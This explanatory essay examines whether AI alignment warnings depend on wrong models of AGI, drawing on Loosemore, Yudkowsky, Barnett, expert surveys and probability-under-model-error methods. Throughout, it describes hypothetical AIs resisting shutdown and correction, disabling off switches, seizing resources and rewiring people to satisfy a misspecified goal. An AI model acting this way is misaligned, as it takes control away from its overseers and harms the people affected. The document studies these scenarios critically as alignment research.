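# Do alignment concerns rest on incorrect models of AGI, and should they be dismissed if they do?

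## What the dispute is about

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Much of the concern in this field is about machines that do not exist yet, so anyone who warns about them, or calls them harmless, must assume something about how they will work. Critics object that the warnings rest on mistaken assumptions about how engineers will build a general intelligence, how it will learn and why it would act. Some conclude that the warnings deserve no further attention. Defenders reply that the danger follows from what such a machine could do, whatever its design.

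### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds capable humans across most cognitive tasks. A single system could draft a contract, debug a program and plan a laboratory experiment, and could learn an unfamiliar job about as fast as a competent newcomer. A superintelligence would far exceed the best humans.

Writers define AGI differently. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* says it is typically defined as the ability to do any cognitive task at least as well as the average human, but objects that the tasks people then count are an arbitrary selection, those that engineers can measure and firms can sell. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes requires much more in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), where an AGI could write a business plan, found the company and bring it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help. Some AI executives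 say that AGI is already here, a claim that Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* calls contentious. People can disagree about whether AGI is here even if they agree about everything today's systems do.

The architecture of an AI system is its design, which covers its parts, the connections between them and how its makers train or program it. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and usually goes through further training to follow instructions, reason and use tools. A chess program that searches through moves by hand-written rules has a different architecture. A model of AGI is a broader set of assumptions about how people will build a general intelligence, how it will learn and how it will come to act on goals. One such model is that language models will become AGI if they get large enough. Byrnes instead expects "brain-like AGI", which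 would run a learning algorithm that is similar to the human cortex's and that nobody has yet worked out.

An alignment concern is the claim that a capable AI system may pursue aims its makers did not intend and cause serious harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) begins its reconstruction of the argument with the stock example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. In this argument, people fail to specify exactly what they want. The system, whatever its final goal, adopts intermediate goals such as staying in operation. It may also improve its own abilities until they far exceed human ones. When people notice the fault and try to correct the system or shut it down, it resists because either step would defeat its goal. By then it can foresee and counter their attempts.

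The second step of that argument often leans on the idea of a utility maximiser, an agent that assigns a number to each outcome and chooses the action with the highest expected number. For an action *a*, the expected utility is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. Take a delivery robot that scores a delivered parcel at 10 and an undelivered one at 0. A route that succeeds nine times in ten is worth 9 to it and a route that succeeds six times in ten is worth 6, so it takes the first. Now add a one-in-five chance that a passer-by switches the robot off on the way. The first route drops to 7.2, and disabling the switch would bring it back to 9.

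Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Even a robot whose only job is mowing a lawn would prefer to stay switched on, not because anyone gave it a wish to survive, but because it scores higher by finishing the job. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the point in 2003 with a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. TyN Magazine's *Drink the Kool-Aid all you want* quotes a version in which the machine works out that it would do better without humans, who might switch it off. Both examples assume a system that foresees the off switch and loses nothing in its own scoring by disabling it. One point of dispute is whether real systems come close enough to that description.

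### Two forecasts

"AGI would be dangerous if someone built it" and "someone will build AGI by 2040" are separate forecasts, and evidence for one is rarely evidence for the other. Much of the dispute comes from people responding to one forecast with arguments about the other.

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport complains that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the alignment field, discussed the dangers of superintelligence for an entire interview without explaining how anyone would create it. Newport compares this to a conference talk on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus, where the audience would first want to know why the speaker expects cloned dinosaurs. He thinks that people who had spent years asking what would happen *if* superintelligence existed began, after the release of ChatGPT, to ask what would happen *when* it did.

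Yet the book that Yudkowsky was promoting, written with Nate Soares, makes only the conditional forecast. Adler's review, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the two argue for no particular date and do not claim to know whether superintelligence will need something beyond language models. The lack of a plan for building superintelligence therefore weakens any case for urgency, and Newport has a point there, but it does not weaken their argument about danger. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* makes much the same distinction. It grants that a superintelligence with long-term plans and no particular wish for human welfare would wipe us out, but faults the book for leaving other assumptions undefended. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects only to the date, blaming people who warn that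 AGI is near for believing hype about language models. He could be entirely right about that without undermining the conditional forecast.

The probability of an AGI catastrophe by some date is roughly the probability of AGI by that date times the probability of catastrophe given AGI. In a comment under Newport's essay, Byrnes agreed that language models are not on the path to superintelligence, but still considered anything from 20 to 80 percent a reasonable estimate for its arrival within twenty years. Lowering the estimate from 80 to 20 percent divides the probability of catastrophe by four, which is a large reduction but far from enough to dismiss the concern.

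### Three claims that travel together

Critics often treat three claims as one: warnings about AI alignment assume an incorrect model of AGI, the concern behind them depends on that model, and people may therefore dismiss the concern.

Suppose an engineer warns that a bridge will fail under heavy lorries, and she believes the bridge is timber when it is steel. Her warning depends on this mistake if her reason is that timber rots, but not if she compared the weight of the lorries with the bridge's rated load. Even if her reasoning fails completely, the bridge could still collapse, because the steel may have rusted. Checking whether her model is wrong requires evidence about the bridge, and checking whether her warning depends on it requires a close reading of her argument. Deciding whether to dismiss the warning requires an estimate of how likely a collapse is, setting her argument aside,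 and how bad it would be.

Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) claims in a paragraph or two that hopes and fears about AI both assume language models will develop into AGI, that no hard evidence supports this assumption, and that readers should distrust "hypotheticals stacked on hypotheticals". It may well be right about the lack of evidence. But it gives no argument that fears about AI depend on the assumption, and Yudkowsky and Soares are a counterexample because they take no position on how AGI will be designed.

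Yann LeCun's case is harder. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told an interviewer in October 2024 that AI's threat to humanity was "complete B.S." and, as TechSpot reported, that today's language models will not lead to AGI. He told an audience in Paris in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) concludes that his quarrel with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, now concerns the technology as well as the risk. Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) appeared two weeks later. But LeCun also promotes his own architecture as a fuller route to machines that understand the world. If it succeeds, the limits of language models will offer no protection, and his reassurance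 will have to rest on his other premises, chiefly that advanced AI will arrive gradually and that countermeasures will keep up. Those premises need to be assessed separately from his view of language models.

The charge of a wrong model comes from several sides. An older version, pressed by the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, holds that the familiar disaster stories presuppose a machine that reasons by strict logic. Salon's version holds that they presuppose language models. Byrnes thinks a wrong model makes people in the field too hopeful. He estimates, from an insider's impression rather than a survey, that probably more than 95 percent of the people who work on AI alignment, safety and governance see language models as lying on a smooth path to superintelligence. Many of them concede, if asked, that the technology might change fundamentally, but answer every other question as though it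 will not. Byrnes expects a different and more dangerous kind of AI. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that this AI will be ruthless in pursuit of its goals unless there is some future conceptual breakthrough. Salon and Byrnes both start from the premise that language models will not become AGI, but Salon dismisses the concerns and Byrnes is alarmed, so neither conclusion follows from that premise alone.

Optimists also deny that their arguments rest on a particular model of AGI. After Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued that AI is easy to control, one of the pair replied to critics in the comments on *Thoughts on AI is easy to control by Pope and Belrose*: "I flatly deny that our arguments depend on AGI being anything like an LLM" (large language model). Defenders of the warnings say the same about their own arguments. Checking either claim requires going through the premises.

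### What research on the disagreement has found

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of the 1,090 people he emailed. Most of those he contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, and fewer than a tenth were safety researchers. Field defined AGI more strictly than usual, as systems better at STEM research than the best human scientists.

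He asked for agreement with nine statements and found two clusters of opinion. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They think that it will have no goals of its own, that its makers can switch it off, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. People in the other see it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Respondents were generally unfamiliar with AI safety terms. Only 21 percent said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The paper's abstract overstates this by reporting that only 21 percent had heard of the term.) Respondents who knew the term better were somewhat less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated (correlation −0.23).

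Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with its premises. His data are consistent with this but only weakly support it. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its risks, and the short passages on AI risk that he gave respondents barely changed their opinions. Also, 51 percent agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, so many accepted something close to instrumental convergence without knowing the term.

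Two other answers bear more directly on the charge that alignment concerns rest on a wrong model of AGI. Only 27 percent of respondents agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, yet 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least about half the sample therefore shared the concern without agreeing that current methods can produce AGI. "Catastrophic risks" can include deliberate misuse, so not all of that concern is about alignment.

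*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, December 2025) examines recorded arguments instead. Its September 2026 revision covers episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-running interview show. Language models extracted what each guest said about AI risk and broke it into chains of premises of five types: present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. The models then paired every optimistic chain about existential risk with every pessimistic one, making 9,182 pairs, and looked for where the two disagreed. They classed a disagreement as a root if it would remain after any other disagreement was settled.

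| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The two sides mostly want the same outcomes and dispute few facts about the present. They disagree about how AI works and what it will do. Truong and colleagues summarise the split as design versus emergence. Optimists see an artefact whose makers can anticipate its behaviour, while pessimists see a process that develops beyond what humans can foresee. These views nearly match the two clusters that Field found by a different method. The podcast's guests are hardly a sample of experts, and the human check covered only the extraction of the chains, where two reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200. Speakers who forecast existential risk almost always leave the causal and definitional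 premises behind their forecasts unstated, which matters a good deal for anyone judging these arguments.

A judge of such a dispute has to dig those premises out and then decide what follows from them. The questions are the same for a warning and for a reassurance:

1. Which model of AGI does the forecast assume?
2. If that model is doubtful, how far does the forecast's probability fall?
3. Can its author restate it without naming an architecture?
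4. Does it still hold for a rival design?
5. How well does the assumed model fit the systems that exist?
6. What supports a claim that AGI is a certain number of breakthroughs away?
7. What do missing breakthroughs imply about the date?
8. When is the probability that remains small enough to ignore?

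## Find which model the forecast assumes

You can find the model a forecast assumes by listing the premises of its argument, including any unstated ones, and noting the widest class of systems for which each is true. You can then remove one premise at a time and check whether the conclusion still follows from the rest. The forecast assumes a particular design only if it needs a premise that is true of that design and false of others.

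The forecast that a chess program will sacrifice its queen when doing so wins the game assumes that the program picks the moves that most improve its chance of winning, and that it searches far enough ahead to find the win. The forecast also holds for a neural network that meets both conditions, even if the forecaster was picturing a program of hand-written rules.

### Three disaster scenarios

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) claimed that a family of warnings assumes one kind of AGI design and fails if AGI is built differently. He attacked three scenarios and gave each a mocking name.

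The "Gobbling Psychopath" comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who wrote in 2008 that an AGI will, "without special precautions", resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He argued that this behavior would follow from "the intrinsic nature of goal driven systems", without anyone programming it in. His argument is an early statement of instrumental convergence.

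The "Maverick Nanny" comes from an FAQ that Luke Muehlhauser wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped to found. The dopamine drip comes from a 2012 article by Gary Marcus. Muehlhauser suggested that a superintelligence with the goal of maximising human happiness might find it easier to rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars than to maintain a world that suits their complicated wishes. Loosemore replied that we would doubt the sanity of a person who proposed this, so it is odd to call a machine that proposes it superintelligent.

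In Yudkowsky's "Smiley Tiling Berserker" scenario, engineers train a neural network to recognise smiling faces and use its output as the goal of a superintelligence. The network might also classify a microscopic picture of a smiley face as a smiling face. The system would then appear to work during development, but fill the galaxy with tiny smileys once it had the technology. Bill Hibbard, whose ideas Yudkowsky was criticising, replied in 2006 that this AI is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley from a human face.

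Yudkowsky returned to the example in 2011. Even a million training pictures might not rule out the molecular smileys if none of the pictures shows one. He thought people who expect the AI to notice the mistake are imagining a "ghost-in-the-machine" that reads its own code and decides whether to obey it.

Loosemore said that no ghost is necessary, because programmers could add code that compares the AI's plans with what they say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered this and called it "an extremely good idea", but he warned that an AI whose goal was to make its programmers satisfied with the code might do so by rewiring their brains. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version posted on the forum LessWrong, Loosemore objected that such a machine should have asked before rewiring anyone. He blamed a hidden assumption that efficiency outranks every other directive,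 and said that a trivial reordering of the directives would prevent the scenario.

This misreads the example. The goal of Yudkowsky's machine is satisfaction, and rewiring produces the most satisfaction, wherever efficiency stands in the list. The machine isn't skipping a check to save effort. A different check might work, such as a rule against acting on people without asking them first. Yudkowsky replied that programmers can get the checking code wrong too, which is true but shows only that the machine might fail.

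### The design that Loosemore blamed

Loosemore traced all three scenarios to a class of designs that he called Canonical Logical AI. A system of this class has the following features:

- Its basic symbols each stand for something identifiable in the world.
- Logical rules join the symbols into propositions, each with some degree of truth, and derive new propositions from old ones.
- The symbols have no inner workings that could make their combinations behave unpredictably.
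- A goal system stores goals as propositions, breaks them into subgoals and acts to maximise expected utility.

He allowed such a system to use neural networks at its edges, for instance to process images.

Loosemore thought the fatal flaw was an assumption that people add to this design, the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". A system that follows the doctrine may reach uncertain conclusions, but it never reconsiders them, whatever the context. A superintelligence would know that its symbols fit the world loosely, that new information overturns old, and that it must often cut its searches short. Its engineers would also tell it that the dopamine plan resulted from a design error. To go ahead, it would have to treat its reasoning as infallible while knowing that it is not, and Loosemore did not believe any coherent intelligence could tolerate that. He expected it to notice the contradiction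 and redesign itself. In a longer version of the argument, he added that a system that ignored inconvenient facts in this way would have done so throughout its development, and so would never have become superintelligent.

It would turn into what he called a Swarm Relaxation Intelligence. In this design, many elements, each with its own internal machinery, adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. A weak constraint is a consideration that others can outweigh. For example, someone deciding whether to wake a sleeping friend weighs the hour, the urgency and the friend's temper together instead of following a single rule. The system's goals would work the same way, so one badly written goal could not dominate its behavior.

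Loosemore then counted the working examples of each design. Nobody had built a logical AI that functions at anything near the human level, but he counted "approximately seven billion" swarm relaxation intelligences, by which he meant people. This compares machines with humans, and in a popular version for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he conceded that nobody had built a swarm relaxation AGI either. People are also poor evidence that the design is safe, since many of them understand exactly what others want and do something else.

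The diagnosis fits some of his targets better than others. Muehlhauser and Helm had described a "Golem Genie" of enormous power that "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values", which is close to the machine he had in mind. The smiley-face example is not close to it, because the part that fails is a trained neural network, which belongs with the designs he preferred. Only the goal system that maximises the network's output comes from the logical tradition.

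### Understanding an intention and acting on it

The main reply to Loosemore is that a system can understand what its makers meant without being motivated to do it. A commenter under the longer version put this simply. Programmers write a measure, B001, that they hope captures benevolence, and the AI uses its intelligence to raise B001. It may well realise that people would have preferred a different measure, B002, but nothing in it acts on B002.

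Suppose a world of people in jars scores 100 on B001 and 5 on B002, while a free and flourishing society scores 60 on B001 and 95 on B002. A system that knows all four scores and chooses by B001 will pick the jars. More intelligence will not change its choice, because it has no false belief to correct. If the programmers protest, it will learn nothing new.

The contradiction Loosemore described therefore does not arise, because his doctrine concerns beliefs and the choice of jars comes from a goal. He would be right about a system whose goal was to do whatever its makers intended, if it mistakenly believed they intended the jars. For that system, a protest from its makers would be strong evidence of error.

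Loosemore answered that he was using "benevolence" in its ordinary sense and that the commenter was assuming the point in dispute. Another commenter accused him of equivocation. If the word means the coded measure, the AI is correct to believe that the jars are benevolent, but if it means ordinary benevolence, nothing in the scenario shows that the AI believes this. He dismissed the charge as pedantry, but it is sound. He also put the chance that a machine designed to have empathy would be a psychopath near zero (his text says "close to 1", evidently a slip), "assuming the designers knew what empathy was, and knew how to design it", which would require them to have solved most of the alignment problem.

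Rob Bensinger, who later worked at MIRI, made the same reply in "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He argues that programmers cannot just tell a young AI to adopt better values once it is clever enough to understand them, because someone has to code that instruction too, and there is "no ghost in the machine" to know what the programmer meant by it (quoted in Matthew Barnett's 2023 *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*). MIRI's 2017 research agenda compared this to people, who can learn that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction and still use contraceptives. People are also Loosemore's own example of swarm relaxation, so the gap between understanding and caring cannot be limited to logical machines.

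### Which premises need a logical design

Here is the happiness-maximiser argument in full, together with the premise that Loosemore attributed to it.

| Premise | Systems it is true of |
|---|---|
| 1. The system's goal differs from what its makers want. | Any system whose makers write or train its goal imperfectly |
| 2. The system pushes that goal as far as it can. | Utility maximisers and systems that behave much like them |
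| 3. The outcome that scores highest is terrible for people. | Systems with very powerful options and a goal that omits much of what people value |
| 4. Learning what its makers meant does not change its goal. | Any system whose goal does not refer to their intentions |
| 5. People cannot stop it. | Systems far more capable than people |
| 6. The system treats its own conclusions as beyond doubt. | Logical systems that follow the infallibility doctrine |

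Strike out the premise about infallibility and the conclusion still follows. Loosemore spent most of his paper refuting something the argument can do without.

None of the other premises mentions symbols or logic, but they still may not be true of every design. The premise most open to challenge is that the system pushes one goal as far as it can. A trained network might do that, but a mind that balances thousands of weak considerations might not, and then the argument would not lead to the jars. Loosemore could have drawn this objection from his description of swarm relaxation, and it is better than the one he built his case on. It would still need evidence that engineers will build AGI that way and that its goals will behave as he expects.

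Omohundro's claim assumes less about the machine than the happiness argument does. It doesn't require the infallibility doctrine, although Loosemore thought that only a machine with that doctrine could pursue resources so single-mindedly. The delivery robot would still gain by disabling its off switch even if it doubted every one of its beliefs. Later formal work on power-seeking tries to establish how often that incentive arises.

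Loosemore also relies on assumptions when he argues that his logical AI would make itself safe. The AI must detect the contradiction, care more about removing it than about its present goal, and choose a redesign that changes its goals along with its reasoning. A happiness maximiser has no reason to take the last step. It could make its reasoning about facts as flexible as possible and still keep its goal, since a different goal would lead to less of what it now maximises. Loosemore therefore assumes a machine in which a drive for consistency overrides everything else, which is at least as specific as the model he attacks.

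### The dispute after GPT-4

Human requests always leave things out. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026) points out that a competent person generally fills the gaps from context or knows to ask. The genies in the old examples did neither. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that usually did what people meant and not just what they typed, and many people concluded that MIRI had been wrong.

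Barnett made a more careful version of the case. He distinguished three tasks:

- getting an AI to understand human values;
- value specification, which means producing a function that people can consult and that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would;
- getting an AI to act on that function.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had never thought getting an AI to understand human values was the hard part. But he argued that MIRI had expected it to be hard to specify those values, as well as to get an AI to act on them, and that GPT-4 had gone a long way towards solving specification. An AI that understood human values might still lie about them or stay silent, whereas anyone can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and get a sensible answer. His evidence included a 2016 paper in which Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no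 easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares also called the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods, a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail at anything like the cauldron task.

In the comments on the post, Yudkowsky replied that at no point since 1996 had he thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what humans approve of. He said the complexity of human values makes it harder to get them into an AI's preferences, and that predicting them accurately does not put them there. In another reply, MIRI's side compared consulting GPT-4 with dialling a random number and asking whoever answers what is good. That instruction is also short, they argued, but nobody thinks it solves alignment. Critics of MIRI answered that a language model inside the system, unlike a stranger on the telephone,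 would share the system's information and keep up with its speed. They added that if an AI were made to think in written language, people could read its reasoning. MIRI's side agreed that this might be of some use but denied that it solves a major part of the problem.

Yudkowsky refutes a claim that Barnett had explicitly said he was not making. Barnett has the stronger case on specification, though not an overwhelming one. MIRI's 2017 agenda did call it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's full intentions for a machine, but it also proposed that machines could learn values from data. Learning from data has worked better, or at least sooner, than MIRI expected. Bensinger has conceded that he and Yudkowsky did not foresee AI handling language this well so early. This success weakens one reason for believing that an AI's goal will differ from what its makers want, which is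 that nobody can state what they want, but it does not show that the goal will match.

Barnett restated his view a year later and put more weight on behaviour. He recalled that around 2015, many people who wrote about AI safety expected designers to give an AI a specific goal, which it would then follow rigidly to a disastrous extreme. Language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended, so the worry is misguided when applied to them. This is evidence about what the models do as well as what they know, so it is not answered by pointing out that a system can understand what people want without caring about it.

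The best answer came from Vojta Kovarik, a commenter who shares MIRI's reading of its old arguments. He accepted that current language models care about our preferences, but said the problem was always to make powerful AIs care *robustly*. Such an AI would have no other goals that conflict with our preferences, would apply them correctly in new situations, and would keep to them when it optimised far harder. He said his view would shift if users could not trick language models into breaking their rules, even without extra filters. He assumes that good behaviour under weak optimisation may not last under strong optimisation. Experiments on trained networks can test at least part of that assumption, which does not depend on the AI having a logical design.

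### How this step goes wrong

Critics often attack an illustration as if it were a premise. A reader can spot this by replacing the example and checking whether the objection still applies. Hibbard objected that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a face. Yudkowsky changed the example himself by supposing that the goal somehow excluded every tiny smiley and every doll. In his version, the AI would then fill space with as many real smiling faces as the available matter allowed. MIRI's agenda gives another example, a machine that cures cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects. Neither example involves confusion about faces, so Hibbard's objection applies to neither. Sometimes, though, an example is the only support for a premise, and then an objection to the example counts against the premise until the defender gives another reason.

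Defenders can also rely too much on an illustration. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Its user wants his mother out of a burning building. The device has a Regret Button for emergencies, but a flaming beam crushes him before he can press it, which meets the condition that nobody presses it. Yudkowsky later added a note saying that the essay is about what an AI values, not what it can understand. One later reviewer of Barnett's post found that reading implausible. On either reading, the pump has no mind, so the story illustrates how much a wish leaves out but is not evidence about how an intelligent system would treat a wish.

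The opposite mistake is to keep a conclusion while replacing its premises without saying so. One sign is that people stop counting evidence against the conclusion and don't explain why. The remedy is to write the older and newer arguments side by side, with dates. In Bensinger's essay, programmers write a faulty goal into the machine. In more recent versions, training produces drives that nobody chose. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares observed that the human taste for sweet things looked harmless until people were clever enough to manufacture endless tasty food. This argument requires only a process that shapes drives under one set of options and a creature that later creates others, with no need for code or logic. It also assumes that AI systems will acquire drives in roughly the way evolution gave us ours. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* concentrates on the first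 premise of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that current methods will give AIs alien motives, and is more optimistic than they are that AIs with such motives might still be safe. The newer argument may be sound, but the difficulty of writing human values in code doesn't support it.

Changing an argument is legitimate when its author admits the change. Bensinger has acknowledged that some points in his essay now look false, including the idea that anyone could give an AGI a hand-written utility function.

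Critics change premises too. Loosemore's longer version quotes Omohundro's condition, "without special precautions", and then says Omohundro is convinced that every AI will become a psychopath "no matter how well it is designed". Readers can catch this kind of change by comparing the qualifiers in a quotation with those in the paraphrase.

A change in the meaning of a word is harder to see. One commenter advised Loosemore to rewrite his argument without "good", "benevolent", "friendly" or any synonym, and to check whether it still made sense. Rewording "human values" in the same way would have helped the dispute over GPT-4. Some people meant the answers people give when asked what is right, and others meant what humanity would want after long reflection. GPT-4 is good evidence that a machine can supply people's everyday answers, but much weaker evidence about what they would conclude on reflection.

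## Work out what a doubtful model does to the probability

If a forecast assumes a doubtful model, you have reason to trust its figure less. To choose a replacement, you also need to know how likely the event is if the model is wrong. Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute showed how to combine that probability with the original figure when judging scientific safety reports. Their method works equally well for warnings and reassurances about AI.

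### The formula

In *Probing the Improbable* (2008; journal version 2010), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg imagine a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes the report's argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs and A that the argument is sound. The report gives P(X | A), the probability of X given A, but the reader wants P(X).

The argument is either sound or unsound, so P(X) is the probability of X together with A plus the probability of X without A. The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. This gives

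P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

P(X | not A) is the residual probability, the chance that the event happens even if the argument is unsound.

Suppose the report has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of a catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The second term is then one in a million. The first adds only about one in a billion, so the total is roughly a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. If the report instead said the catastrophe was impossible, P(X | A) would be zero, but the second term would not change.

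The chance that the report is seriously wrong may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers escape retraction, so the rate of serious error is probably higher.

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues split an argument into a theory, a model and a calculation. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory is Newton's account of gravity. The model includes the asteroid's position, speed and mass, and the decision about which other planets to ignore. The calculation turns these into a probability. If T, M and C mean that the three parts are good enough for the purpose, and slips in calculation are independent of the rest, then

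P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

Three parts that each have a 95 percent chance of being adequate make an argument with only an 86 percent chance.

Each part has failed in practice. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the physics of his day did not include radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

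Arguments about AGI rarely contain much calculation, so most of the doubt is about the theory and the model. The theory includes the claim that a utility maximiser would protect its off switch. Critics usually attack the model's assumption that AGI will resemble a utility maximiser.

### The collider reports

Ord and colleagues tested their method on safety reports for particle colliders. Some people feared that a collider might make a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself.

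The safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States relied on an analysis that put the strangelet risk below two in a billion per year. The analysis started from the fact that cosmic rays have long caused similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars we see, and it reached its conclusion in around thirty steps. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the analysis would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing an error, which is over a million times the stated risk.

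Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument in 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. They corrected the argument and estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year.

The 2008 report on black holes at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was better protected against error because it used three arguments in sequence. First, tiny black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, the ones that cosmic rays make would carry electric charge and stop inside the Earth, so we would already know whether they were dangerous. If they also lost their charge, the dangerous kinds would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still observe.

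Ord and colleagues praised the report's thoroughness but did not think it should settle the question. For illustration, they supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the machine. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the probability of disaster would have to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the report had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a serious flaw, the probability of disaster given such a flaw would have to be under 0.15 percent. They thought it too bold to assume the probability was that low without further argument.

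I would put the residual probability lower than they seem to, because most errors in a safety report don't change how safe the machine is.

In the strangelet case, the original argument was unsound, but the repaired one gave an even smaller estimate of the risk. P(X | not A) therefore has to average over errors that leave the conclusion intact as well as errors that overturn it.

Even so, no safety report can support probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which Michelangelo Mangano, co-author of the LHC report, mentioned in a talk at Oxford. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that the chance of such an estimate being wrong is far larger than the estimate itself. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2026) recalls that when he criticised the strangelet assessments in 2000, colleagues resisted even the elementary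 point that stakes matter. The stakes matter because a bound of 2 in 100,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth still allows for about 100,000 expected deaths.

### A warning and a reassurance about AI

The numbers in this table are illustrations, not estimates. X is a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

| | Warning | Reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of X if the model is right | 30% | 0.1% |
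| Credence in the model | 20% | 80% |
| Probability of X if the model is wrong | 5% | 10% |
| Contribution if the model is right | 6% | 0.08% |
| Contribution if the model is wrong | 4% | 2% |
| Total | 10% | about 2% |

The warning's probability falls by two thirds, as its critics would expect. The reassurance's probability rises to about twenty times its stated figure, even though the reader trusts its model four times as much as the warning's.

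The two columns describe different readers. One person can hold only one probability for X, so someone who gets 10 percent from the warning and 2 percent from the reassurance has to revise at least one estimate. To keep the 10 percent while believing there is an 80 percent chance that the reassurance holds, they would have to put the chance of catastrophe at about 50 percent if it fails.

If a critic refutes the warning's model completely, the credence in it drops to zero, but the total probability only falls from 10 percent to 5 percent. It would be a mistake to conclude that the danger has gone, because a bad argument can still have a true conclusion. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes uses an invalid method but gets the right answer, 1/4.

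A refutation can still lower the residual probability. If most of your old 10 percent estimate of a catastrophe came from the refuted argument, the residual should be whatever probability you would have given without it. Your other reasons for expecting a catastrophe are also weaker if they share that argument's mistake.

### Forecasts close to zero or one

The formula can be rearranged to show how far model error moves a forecast:

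P(X) − P(X | A) = P(not A) × [P(X | not A) − P(X | A)].

The warning moved by 20 percentage points and the reassurance by only 2. But the reassuring forecast started at 0.1 percent, so anyone who had planned for that risk would have planned for about a twentieth of the adjusted risk. A forecast of 50 percent is less sensitive to doubt about its model. With 80 percent credence in the model, and a probability anywhere from 20 to 80 percent if the model is wrong, the total stays between 44 and 56 percent.

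Doubt about a model weakens a near-certain warning as much as a near-certain reassurance. If a model gives a 99 percent chance of catastrophe, but we have only 70 percent credence in it and would put the chance at 20 percent if it is wrong, the overall chance is about 75 percent. The chance of escaping catastrophe rises from 1 percent to 25 percent. A forecast of the 2016 US presidential election was similarly sensitive to its assumptions. Sam Wang gave Hillary Clinton, who lost, a 99 percent chance of winning on the assumption that the polls would be off by only about 0.8 percent. According to Washington Monthly, an assumed error of 5 percent would have cut that chance to 68 percent.

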